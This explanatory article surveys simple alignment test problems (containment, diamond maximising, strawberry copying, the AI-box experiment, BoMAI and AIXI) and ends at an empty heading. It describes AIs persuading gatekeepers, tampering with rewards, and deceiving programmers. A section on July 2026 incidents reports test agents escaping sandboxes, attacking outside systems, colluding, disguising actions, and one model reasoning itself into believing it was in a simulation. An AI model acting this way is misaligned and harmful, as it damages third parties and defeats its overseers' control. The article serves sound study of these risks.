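# Simple test problems for AI alignment plans: containment, diamonds, strawberries and doing nothing

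## Why researchers test alignment plans on simple tasks

A "hello, world" program is a short program that prints a greeting. It is usually the first program a student writes in a new language, and experienced programmers use it to check that an unfamiliar machine works. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, has a handful of test problems with a similar use. In each one, researchers imagine giving a very capable AI a simple task, such as copying a strawberry, and ask whether a proposed method of controlling the AI would work. They do this to see which difficulties the method can handle.

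In *Getting Started*, the opening lesson of their textbook on the C language, Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie describe printing the words "hello, world" as "a big hurdle". The student has to create the program text somewhere, compile it (translate it into instructions the machine can run), load it, run it and find out where the output went. If any step fails, the greeting doesn't appear. Because the greeting adds almost no difficulty of its own, a failure has to come from one of these steps. Success proves much less, since a machine that prints two words may still fail at running a payroll. The difficulty of getting the greeting to print can sometimes also show how hard a language is to use. Malbolge, which its designer deliberately made hard to use, existed for two years before anyone announced a working version of the program, and a code generator had written it.

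Nobody can run the alignment tests, because they call for an AI that does not exist. Researchers test plans by argument instead. One person describes a plan, and others look for the step where it goes wrong. The best-known tasks for the AI are to stay contained, to make as much diamond as possible, to guard a diamond in a vault and report truthfully whether it is still there, to fill a cauldron and accept an off switch, to do nothing, and to copy a strawberry and then stop. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of alignment, used the cauldron task in a talk, under the heading "Simple bright ideas going wrong". The Future of Life Institute published the transcript.

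### What the tasks take for granted

The AI in these tasks is nearly always a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. *The Problem*, an introductory case for treating AI as an extreme danger, also includes economic and military capacity in its definition. Assuming a superintelligence rules out incompetence as the explanation if, for example, the AI wrecks a town while copying a strawberry.

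Many of the tasks also assume that the AI has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. In the standard mathematics the number belongs to a whole possible future and not to a single moment. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it weights each outcome's number by its probability and picks the action with the highest total:

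EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) is the number assigned to the outcome. Anything U leaves out adds nothing to the sum.

Directing an AI means getting a capable AI to pursue a goal we choose. Choosing a wise goal is a separate problem. Someone who could make a superintelligence pursue diamonds and nothing else would have solved the first problem, even if people had little need for the diamonds.

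Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, to help with very different goals. A diamond-making AI and a strawberry-copying AI can both do better with more computers and with nobody able to stop them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would push a highly intelligent AI towards taking over the world. Much of the work on simple tasks is a search for exceptions.

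One hoped-for exception is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its operators correct it, limit it or shut it down without resisting. Instrumental convergence works against this. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a summary of one researcher's views, explains that many theoretical agents will not let anyone change their goal, because an agent with a new goal does less for the old one.

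Researchers often go further and ask what program would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited, an approach called unbounded analysis. For chess, the program could simply search every line of play to the end. Diamonds are harder because, according to *Diamond maximizer*, a program with immense computing power might still have to reason under uncertainty about logic and mathematics, deal with other agents that can predict it, and recognise diamond in a universe whose physical laws it did not know in advance. If there are no other agents, the uncertainty about logic also disappears, but the difficulty of recognising diamond remains. A simple task lets researchers remove difficulties in this way, while a realistic one would keep them tangled together. Still, a reader commenting on *Diamond maximizer* doubted that the task was much easier than the problem people care about. If that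 reader is right, the task is a poor first step, though it could still expose a bad plan.

Soares predicts a point, which he named the sharp left turn, at which an AI's abilities extend to new domains but its alignment does not. If he is right, good behaviour before that point is weak evidence about behaviour after it, which is one argument for imagining a superintelligence instead of observing existing systems. Other researchers dispute the prediction.

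### A game of finding the flaw

In 2011 a member of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, turned the practice into a game. The idea came from a London meet-up, where someone had suggested building an AI that cared only about a small geographical area. Someone else replied that it would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. In *The Friendly AI Game*, named after the forum's term for an AI whose goals are safe for humanity, a player posts a utility function, stated as exactly as possible. The others explain how a superhuman intelligence with that function would do something hideous. The game's creator hoped mainly for fun, then for evidence that would convince people the problem is hard, and lastly for a good idea. The creator also warned that a function that survived every attack would still not be proven safe, and that nobody should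 build an AI with it.

A player called Dorikka proposed an AI with the modest job of depositing 100 US dollars in a certain bank account and then shutting down. Its utility function reaches its upper bound when the money arrives, so a second deposit adds no utility. Dorikka also specified that the account should be unconnected to the AI's owner, in case the AI forced the owner to deposit the money.

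Another player, cousin_it, raised the first objection to the words "shut down", asking whether any nanobots (microscopic machines) that the AI had built would also have to shut down or could keep eating the Earth. Dorikka assumed that the AI would control them and could stop them too. But roystgnr pointed out that an order to shut down anything under the AI's control sounds like the sort of event the players were trying to avoid. Dorikka then narrowed the order to "stop executing code and sending signals", and added that an AI ought to be able to move 100 dollars without nanobots. Dorikka said that the task has to be easy, or it is not an interesting problem.

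Nick_Tarleton then objected to the easy version. An AI that can make the deposit with probability 99.9% by ordinary means might gain another 0.099 percentage points by using nanotechnology, or by starting a nuclear war to distract anyone who could get in the way, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman. If U = 1 for any future in which the deposit goes through and U = 0 for all others, expected utility equals the probability of success, which is 0.999 for the ordinary plan and 0.99999 for the war. The war's expected utility is 0.00099 higher because U contains no term for the people it kills. Capping the utility the AI can gain therefore doesn't limit what it will do to gain it.

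Dorikka answered that hacking one bank after another, or stealing someone's card details, would be so fast and easy to repeat that a war would add almost nothing. That may well be true, but it is a guess about which crime works best, and either would satisfy the utility function. Dorikka also wanted to give the shut-down state infinite utility once the job was done, which creates a mathematical problem. Any plan with some chance of ending in that state then has infinite expected utility, so expected utility can no longer rank the bank transfer against the war. A very large finite number restores the ranking, but also the preference for 0.99999 over 0.999. Leaving out the shutdown goal is no better. As Tarleton noted, the only utility left to gain would then lie in far-fetched scenarios where the deposit has not really happened, and the AI would devote everything it has to ruling them out.

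Another player, Costanza, suggested a trivial way to avoid disaster, which was an AI that maximises utility by staying completely inert, "an extremely expensive sentient rock". endoself objected that even this was too vague, because "not changing something" depends on human ideas of which changes matter. The inert AI also shows why a test problem has to require some work. Somebody else proposed an AI that bakes one reasonably good cheesecake by a deadline, cheaply and without breaking property law. A critic compared it to the rock, saying it was harmless only because its goal was minor. The reply was that the minor goal was the whole point, and that making a cheesecake is not so trivial for an AI.

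One weakness of the game, which its proposer foresaw, is that players might fix each flaw by adding another condition and conclude that alignment needs only a long list of special cases. Attackers can also make up facts, and no one in the thread could know whether a war would really add 0.099 points. One participant, AlephNeil, thought it extremely implausible that anyone could build a general AI with an explicitly programmed utility function. That objection is stronger now that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their goals by hand.

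### The cannonball question

An engineer may fairly ask why it matters what would happen if a superintelligence tried to deposit 100 dollars, since nobody needs one for that task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to such doubts with a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015) had already made the argument in essay form.

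The dialogue takes place in a world where people have aircraft but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso assumes that a pilot will reach the Moon by pointing the nose at it and steering. Beth, who works at a rocketry institute with the same initials as MIRI, thinks a rocket aimed this way will miss, and that nobody can yet describe a path that would get there. She is working on a simpler problem than rocket design: at what angle and speed to fire a cannonball so that it would forever circle a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere.

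Alfonso protests that nobody is going to fire a spacecraft out of a cannon. Beth agrees. Her point is that anyone who could plot a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball easy, so people who cannot solve the cannonball are not ready for the Moon. With Newton's laws the answer takes one line. Fire the ball horizontally, at the speed where gravity bends its path exactly as fast as the ground curves away:

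v = √(gR)

With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and an Earth radius R of about 6,370 kilometres, that comes to roughly 7.9 kilometres per second. The same reasoning, with gravity weakened by distance, gives the Moon's orbital speed. Working on steering fins and lunar telescopes would not have led Alfonso to either number.

Beth also likes simplified questions because elaborate designs make criticism easy to dismiss. If a critic explains how a rocket might miss, a designer with an elaborate flowchart of gears and rudders can always reply that this rocket won't do that. A simplified design is definite enough for the critic to find the failure and for the designer to admit it. The LessWrong game asked for exact utility functions for the same reason. Beth gives a plan that merely sounds plausible a roughly 0% chance of working, and one that seems extremely solid perhaps 85%. Yudkowsky does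 not derive these figures, but uses them to express how hard he thinks the problem is.

MIRI had named its own counterpart to the cannonball in 2015. The task was to program an incredibly powerful computer to reliably produce as much diamond as possible, given internet access, an automated factory and large sums of money. MIRI thought that researchers who could do this would have completed a large share of alignment research. An engineer on an alignment forum asked why anyone would set such a lofty goal when they could split the work into small jobs, such as laying out the factory, ordering the equipment and checking the construction against the plans. A defender of MIRI's approach replied that a sane developer would do just that. Nobody is supposed to build the diamond maker, but solving the puzzle would suggest that people had become less confused about how to aim a powerful system.

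The dialogue does not show that AI is really like rocketry in Beth's world, and even one of its defenders conceded that it states Yudkowsky's view of the field without arguing for it. A commenter on the 2015 essay raised a common criticism, that such work resembles tenth-century Chinese philosophers doing safety research for the Saturn V based on fire arrows. The reply was that it is more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which is hard but possible. That reply works only if the researchers have chosen a subject that will prove as useful to AI as calculus was to rocketry. MIRI itself observed that early theorists might have spent their time on the aether, without being able to tell in advance that it was a dead end.

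Other readers asked why the rocket builders shouldn't launch, miss and learn from the failure. Beth says little about this, except that she expects the theory to take the longest to work out. After a missed Moon shot, another crew can try again, so the case for doing theory first depends on a claim from outside the story that the first misaligned superintelligence may leave nobody to make a second attempt.

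### Choosing a good question

If a simple question can reveal confusion, the choice of question matters. The organisers of a planned talent contest for students offered up to 500 dollars for ideas in a post titled *$500 bounty for alignment contest ideas*. They wanted a question that takes a few sentences or pictures to explain, involves a core challenge of alignment without stating it, and makes sense to a bright teenager who has never studied machine learning. A contestant should be able to answer in a few hours or several hundred words, and to give a good answer without solving the entire alignment problem. Above all, the answers should show whether a person notices the hard parts, avoids assuming them away and can rule out bad solutions.

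The organisers had started from a task of Yudkowsky's: get an AI to place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, and then do nothing else. Soares had remarked that it captures two core challenges at once, directing a capable AI and making it corrigible. The organisers liked that but worried that contestants would get lost in molecular biology. No one today can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so a newcomer naturally starts designing a machine to do it, which is meant to be left to the superintelligence. The bank deposit task had a milder form of the same problem, and Dorikka and Tarleton did end up comparing cyber-attacks with nanotechnology.

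The organisers also disliked that the strawberry task has few impressive answers short of a full solution to alignment. This is a serious defect in a contest, because nearly everyone would score zero. It matters less when the task is used to test a plan that its inventor claims is complete.

Two other candidates also had faults. Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a puzzle from the research group ARC, has clear pictures and keeps people from dwelling on what the AI can do, but it is long and tied to ARC's own approach. The Sorcerer's Apprentice from Disney's *Fantasia* is quick to grasp, but its link to alignment needs explaining and a cartoon may seem childish. One reply to the offer suggested an AI told to make 17 paperclips. This example requires no biology, and it goes wrong much as the bank deposit did. An AI that will not settle for a 99% chance of success might make a vast number of paperclips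 to be sure that at least 17 count.

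## Keeping a superintelligence contained

The containment task is to get something useful from a superintelligence while letting it affect the world only through a channel its operators choose. The channel might be a screen of text, or a single lamp that lights up for "yes". Part of the appeal is that the operators would not need to get the AI's goals right. A machine whose goal is to turn the Earth into diamond seems harmless if it can only print sentences.

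It is easy to contain an AI that nobody uses. The operators could shut the computer in a metal room, cut the cables and never look at the screen, but the AI would then be as useless as the inert AI from the LessWrong game. To get any benefit, they have to let out information that people will act on. Suppose they ask for a malaria treatment and the AI prints a recipe. A factory makes the drug and a million patients take it. The AI has then affected a million people without leaving its room, through the channel the operators chose. A narrower channel reduces the risk without removing it. If the AI can only answer yes or no to "Is this drug safe?", a false yes can still lead patients to take a harmful drug.

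Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, list four ways a powerful AI might get round a restriction: acting through people, building tools or copies of itself, disrupting whatever enforces the restriction, or doing something its designers had not foreseen. They take no position on whether AI will cause human extinction, but set out conditions a model must meet to help settle the question. One condition is that any restriction on the AI must be part of the world the AI acts on. If a thought experiment stipulates that nothing gets out of the box, the AI loses by definition and we learn nothing. A real box consists of walls, code and staff, all of which the AI might be able to affect.

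### Gatekeepers, oracles and test containers

In 2002, Yudkowsky tested whether a person could be talked into releasing a confined AI. In his AI-box experiment, he played the AI and someone else played its gatekeeper. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that he persuaded gatekeepers to let him out even though they had a financial reason to refuse, and that other people later repeated the result. A few role-plays cannot establish how often a trained guard would give in, but they are evidence against confidently predicting that a person with a good reason to refuse will keep refusing. A superintelligence could also be more persuasive than a human.

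*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Bostrom first suggested the name, and the paper covers physical confinement, the chance that the oracle manipulates its questioners, and which questions are safe to ask. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

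Babcock and his co-authors were more concerned with testing an AI whose abilities nobody yet knows. They use "containment" to mean preventing the AI from tampering with its surroundings without permission and keeping the developers' observations of it accurate. An AI disconnected from the network might still falsify its own logs, so a container has to protect them. It also has to halt the AI if it strays outside its limits, restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and keep simultaneous tests from passing information to each other. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no available software met all their requirements.

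Their example of why an AI might break out is a program that plays *Super Mario Brothers* for the highest possible score. Human players had already found bugs that let them set the score to 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, the largest number that fits in the game's score field. An AI could find those bugs too. It might then discover that the software running the game can store a larger number, and break into that software to get it. The AI would have escaped from two enclosures, raising its score each time, with no goal other than points.

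Developers test an AI to find out whether it is dangerous, but if it is, the test itself may be unsafe. Stronger containers also make the AI less useful or harder to develop. Babcock and his co-authors call a measure light if it takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. They call it heavy if it severely limits what the AI can do or how easily people can develop it, as restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016, but unlikely to be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. They proposed several layers of protection with alarms in the outer ones, so that developers could shut the AI down after it broke through the first layer and before it broke through the next.

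### The halting-problem proof

A program might be able to replace the human gatekeeper, since it would not get tired or feel sorry for the AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no program could do the job perfectly. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their argument in 2021.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" describes the AI as a program R that takes in data D about the state of the world and acts on the result. Containing the AI means letting R run when it would do no harm and blocking it when it would. This requires a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not.

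The argument depends on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose that a program called Halt could do this. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. Contrary loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, Contrary would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so Halt cannot exist.

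Alfonseca and his co-authors then write a very small program. T is any program at all, and I is any input to it:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    run HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for any routine that harms people and then finishes. The authors assume that T harms nobody, because it is pure calculation with no connection to the outside. (Their proof that containment is impossible therefore assumes one perfectly contained calculation.) HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T stops, which gives:

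Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T stops on I

Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem for every T and I. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, suppose T checks the even numbers above 2, one at a time, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that no such number exists. The harm checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous with this T.

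The paper extends the result to superintelligence by assuming that such an AI could simulate any program, and that its programming language contains at least one harmful routine. But the core of the proof has little to do with superintelligence or harm. If we replace HarmHumans() with a line that prints "hello, world" and prevent T from printing anything, the same steps prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will print the greeting. Yet anyone who reads Kernighan and Ritchie's "hello, world" program can see that it will. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the builders of an AI need to know about only one. For some programs, every attempt at proof may fail, but the builders can choose a different design, such as one that cuts off every calculation after a billion steps. We can always determine whether a program stops within a billion steps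 by running it for that long.

A gatekeeper also doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues require it to block everything harmful and allow everything else, but a cautious operator could refuse to run any program without a formal proof that it is harmless. Checking a formal proof is mechanical and always finishes. The operator will turn away some harmless programs, because a checker that always finished, accepted every harmless program and refused every harmful one would be the Harm function, which cannot exist. Read this way, the theorem describes another trade-off between safety and usefulness.

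The authors anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers prove programs correct in areas such as train scheduling, but only for highly restricted kinds of program and input. They argue that nobody could accept such restrictions on a superintelligence worth building, which would take in the state of the whole world and work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about engineering, and the halting problem does not support it.

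A worse problem for a gatekeeper who insists on proofs is specifying what they should establish. In HaltHarm, harm is already labelled. Kovarik and colleagues reject such models as uninformative, giving the example of an AI with two actions called "help" and "harm". A real proof would need a mathematical definition of harm and a model of how people respond to what the AI prints. For example, proving that the malaria program only writes text to a screen would not show whether the drug is safe.

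### A boxed agent with no reason to leave

Walls and gatekeepers don't change an AI's motives. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, an agent meant to gain nothing by getting out. It learns by reinforcement, meaning that it receives a numerical reward and learns which actions bring more of it. Such an agent would normally have a strong reason to seek power, since by taking over the world it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence.

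BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The work comes in episodes of m steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, with a reward of 0 for each remaining step, and only then does the door open. A new episode begins when an operator returns and starts it. At step j of episode i the agent tries to maximise this:

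V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) ]

E is the expected value, and each r is the reward at one step. The sum ends when the episode does. Suppose the agent considers persuading the operator to build a factory that makes robots. The operator can't start until the door opens, and by then every reward in the sum is fixed. The factory adds nothing to V, so the agent has no reason to ask for it, even if it knows the plan would work.

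Cohen and his co-authors point out a gap in this argument. The rewards are numbers in the computer's memory, and someone outside could later change them. The agent might therefore suppose that its true reward is whatever the memory ends up containing, and try to trick the operator into starting a process that alters it. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, that theory fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the correct one, so the agent can't tell from experience which is right.

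They make the agent favour the correct theory from the start. It considers a huge number of world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and what reward it will get, and acts on the most probable. Each one receives a starting weight that falls with the amount of memory it uses during an episode:

w ∝ β^ℓ, with 0 < β < 1

Here ℓ is the number of memory cells. A model that predicts a reward from later events outside has to work out those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. If that takes 10 more cells and β is ½, the model's starting weight is 1/1,024 that of a model that doesn't work them out, other things being equal. If β is 0.01, the ratio is 10⁻²⁰.

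They call a world-model benign if its reward does not depend on anything the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. Their safety theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent always acts on a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1. A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions during some of the early episodes. They expect the agent to do far better than the mentor.

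These theorems need strong assumptions. The agent's collection of world-models must include a correct one, which makes the collection so large that no real computer could run BoMAI. The theorems also assume that nobody tampers with the computer and that no information leaves the room. The safety theorem further assumes that every sufficiently accurate but non-benign model uses more memory than the correct one. Cohen and colleagues defend this mainly by intuition, with some evidence that successful learning programs use more memory in larger environments. That evidence falls far short of establishing the assumption.

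The guarantee also applies only "from some episode onwards", and nobody knows which episode. A smaller β makes the eventual result more certain but may delay it, because the memory penalty also puts accurate models at a disadvantage to cruder ones. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal claims about the period before the agent becomes reliably unambitious. It mainly suggests that the agent will learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens. That seems plausible, but the containment task allows no disasters while the AI is still learning.

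Even a completely unambitious BoMAI would aim to convince its operator, and correct answers would help it do so only if the operator could recognise them. Cohen and his co-authors don't count deceiving the operator as a dangerous failure, because people could discover the mistake and adjust the system. They suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against a proposal, to help the operators judge it. This would probably catch many errors. But the agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens after the door opens, so it has no incentive to avoid proposing a malaria drug that looks excellent but causes liver failure a year later.

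### The isolation failures of July 2026

Developers face a smaller version of the containment task when they test AI agents, models that do work on a computer by themselves. They run the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to limit what the agents can reach. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents being tested for hacking skills had reached other organisations' systems.

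OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that the company meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another, although they could fetch approved software for their work. The agents got around both restrictions, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

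As in the *Mario* example, the agents were pursuing a score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' results. The agents behaved much like the imagined bank-deposit AI that starts a war to become slightly surer of success, except that some of them decided the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

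Most of these agents began with a single test to pass, a goal about as short-sighted as BoMAI's interest in one episode. This didn't protect the outside world, because the agents could reach it before their test ended, so a short horizon makes an agent safe only if the room is sealed.

Several of the protections that Babcock and his co-authors requested ten years earlier were missing or failed. Agents in separate tests communicated. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who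 handled a related problem in early July did not grasp its significance.

The incident does not show that the best available containment would have failed, because OpenAI was not using it. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test. These make the agents less inclined to break out, but they do not strengthen the containment itself. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The independent investigation was also limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long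 transcripts.

Anthropic's agents did not have to break out of their test environment to reach the internet. After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open without either company knowing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

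The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that releasing malicious software on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software it released ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model realised its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much about newer models from three uncontrolled cases. Whether trained models stay within their authorised scope is also a separate question from whether containment works.

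Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the exercise. Clearer instructions would be an easy and sensible fix, but they work only with an AI that follows them, and containment is meant for an AI that may not.

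## Writing down the goal of making diamonds

The diamond maximiser problem is about how to give an AI a particular goal, whereas containment is meant to keep operators safe whatever the AI's goal is. Yudkowsky posed the problem in April 2015 in *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. The task is to precisely describe a program that would make about as much diamond as physics allows if it ran on a finite but impossibly large computer.

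Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems to have an exact physical definition. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons, in what chemists call covalent bonds, with exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility function applies to a complete history of the universe, h:

U(h) = Σ τᵢ(h)

Here τᵢ is the time that carbon atom *i* spends bonded to exactly four others, as measured by a clock travelling with the atom. All observers agree on this clock's reading, even if they are moving at different speeds and so disagree about how long the diamond lasts. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, so keeping it for a year adds roughly 3 × 10²⁹ atom-seconds. The agent therefore gains by making diamonds early and protecting them for as long as possible.

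The first published definition mistakenly required three carbon neighbours instead of four, until a reader called Malcolm Ocean noticed. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so an AI with that utility function would have filled the universe with graphite. The corrected version still counts a few things that aren't diamond, such as the central atom in each molecule of neopentane. This does no harm, because solid diamond scores far more per atom. According to *Diamond maximizer*, any exact definition will do if we are confident that whatever scores highest is something we would call diamond.

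### What the set-up removes and what it leaves

You can ask for diamond without defining happiness or fairness. If the problem is still very hard, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason alignment is hard. The problem assumes an enormous computer, which makes this an unbounded analysis, so a solution doesn't have to be efficient.

Several difficulties remain because the agent runs on a computer that is part of the world it is changing. One is the anvil problem, in which an agent that models itself as outside the world might drop an anvil on its own computer without expecting this to affect its thinking. The agent also needs reflective stability, which means that it would keep its goal if it could rewrite itself. If it builds subagents, for example to mine a distant planet, it needs good reason to expect that they will pursue diamond too. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent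 Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that an agent can't work out in advance everything a more intelligent successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent.

Other agents create Newcomblike problems, in which someone's behaviour depends on a prediction of what the agent will choose. Suppose two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They must make the same choice, so cooperation is better. But a program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the other program's choice as fixed, and so it betrays.

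Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball through one of two chutes. Someone who knows exactly how the contraption works may still be unable to calculate which chute the ball will come out of. An agent with a vast computer still faces logical uncertainty if it has to predict other agents whose computers are just as large.

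The agent also has to discover the laws of physics from its observations. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the task as inferring a universe that contains the agent and carries out its computations. Having found a good model of that universe, the agent must recognise diamond in it. Ontology identification is the problem of linking a goal stated in our concepts to an AI's model of the world, whose concepts we don't know in advance. (An ontology here is the collection of things and states that make up the world according to a model.)

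To isolate this last problem, Yudkowsky describes an "unreflective" diamond maximiser. It runs on a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can do unlimited calculation. The machine's only connections to the outside are a stream of sensor readings and a stream of commands. Nothing outside can damage the machine, and the agent can't rewrite itself. Nobody in its world can predict the agent, so Newcomblike problems don't arise, and unlimited calculation removes logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky thinks it is plausible that the main remaining difficulty is then ontology identification. The agent can work out the consequences of any model it considers, but it still needs a way to tell how much diamond those consequences include.

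### Rewarding what the camera shows

Marcus Hutter, one of BoMAI's designers, had already defined AIXI, an agent that uses unlimited computing power. Like BoMAI, AIXI relies on programs that predict its observations and rewards. But it considers every such program, and it initially gives more weight to simpler ones rather than to those that use less memory.

Suppose we try to get AIXI to make diamond by giving it a camera and rewarding it for seeing diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that AIXI would do better by building a machine to take over the camera and show it pictures of diamonds. If the reward is the number of pixels showing diamond and the camera has a million pixels, a photograph of a diamond mountain taped over the lens earns the same 1,000,000 as a real mountain that fills the view, and the photograph is much easier to make.

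Soares and Fallenstein expect the same of any agent that is very good at maximising a function of its observations. They argue that punishing it for tampering would only encourage it to deceive and placate its programmers until it could take control. As evidence that search processes find such shortcuts, they cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The process turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experiment shows that a search can exploit something its designers had not considered, but not that a program will deceive anyone.

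### Counting atoms in the agent's model

An agent that cares about diamond and not about pictures needs a utility function that reads its model of the world. AIXI's models are programs. We know that their output predicts the camera's signal, but we have no general way to interpret what happens inside them. Arbital gives the example of a program that simulates a universe, finds an advanced civilisation there and persuades it to predict the signal. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to locate this civilisation, decode its thoughts and find its concept of diamond. The count would also depend on the civilisation having worked out how much diamond there is in the real world.

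Arbital then considers a more restricted agent, AIXI-atomic. Its programmers know about atoms but have never heard of protons, so every model it considers is a universe of indivisible atoms in one fixed format. Each atom has a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function is now easy to write, and for a single moment it looks like this:

```
diamond = 0
for each atom in the model:
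    if the atom has type 6
    and its list holds exactly four atoms, all of type 6:
        diamond = diamond + 1
```

This would work in a universe of indivisible atoms. In ours, the agent will eventually see the results of a nuclear experiment that its models cannot easily explain. The programmers would like it to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and to keep making diamond. But they never told it to do that, and its models can contain only indivisible atoms. The simplest model that still fits the results is probably a universe in which a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamond in the universe outside that computer. Arbital doesn't predict what such an agent would do to our universe, because the design doesn't determine it.

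It doesn't help to let the agent consider nuclear models while leaving its utility function alone. The function finds no objects of type 6 in those models and returns 0. Suppose the agent gives universes of indivisible atoms a total probability of p, and D(a) is the amount of diamond it expects from action *a* if one of them is real. Then:

EU(a) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × D(a) = p × D(a)

The same p multiplies the score of every action, so as long as p is above zero, it doesn't affect which action scores highest. Even if p is one in a trillion, the agent will choose all its actions for their effects in a kind of universe it believes almost certainly doesn't exist.

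### Protons, isotopes and quantum states

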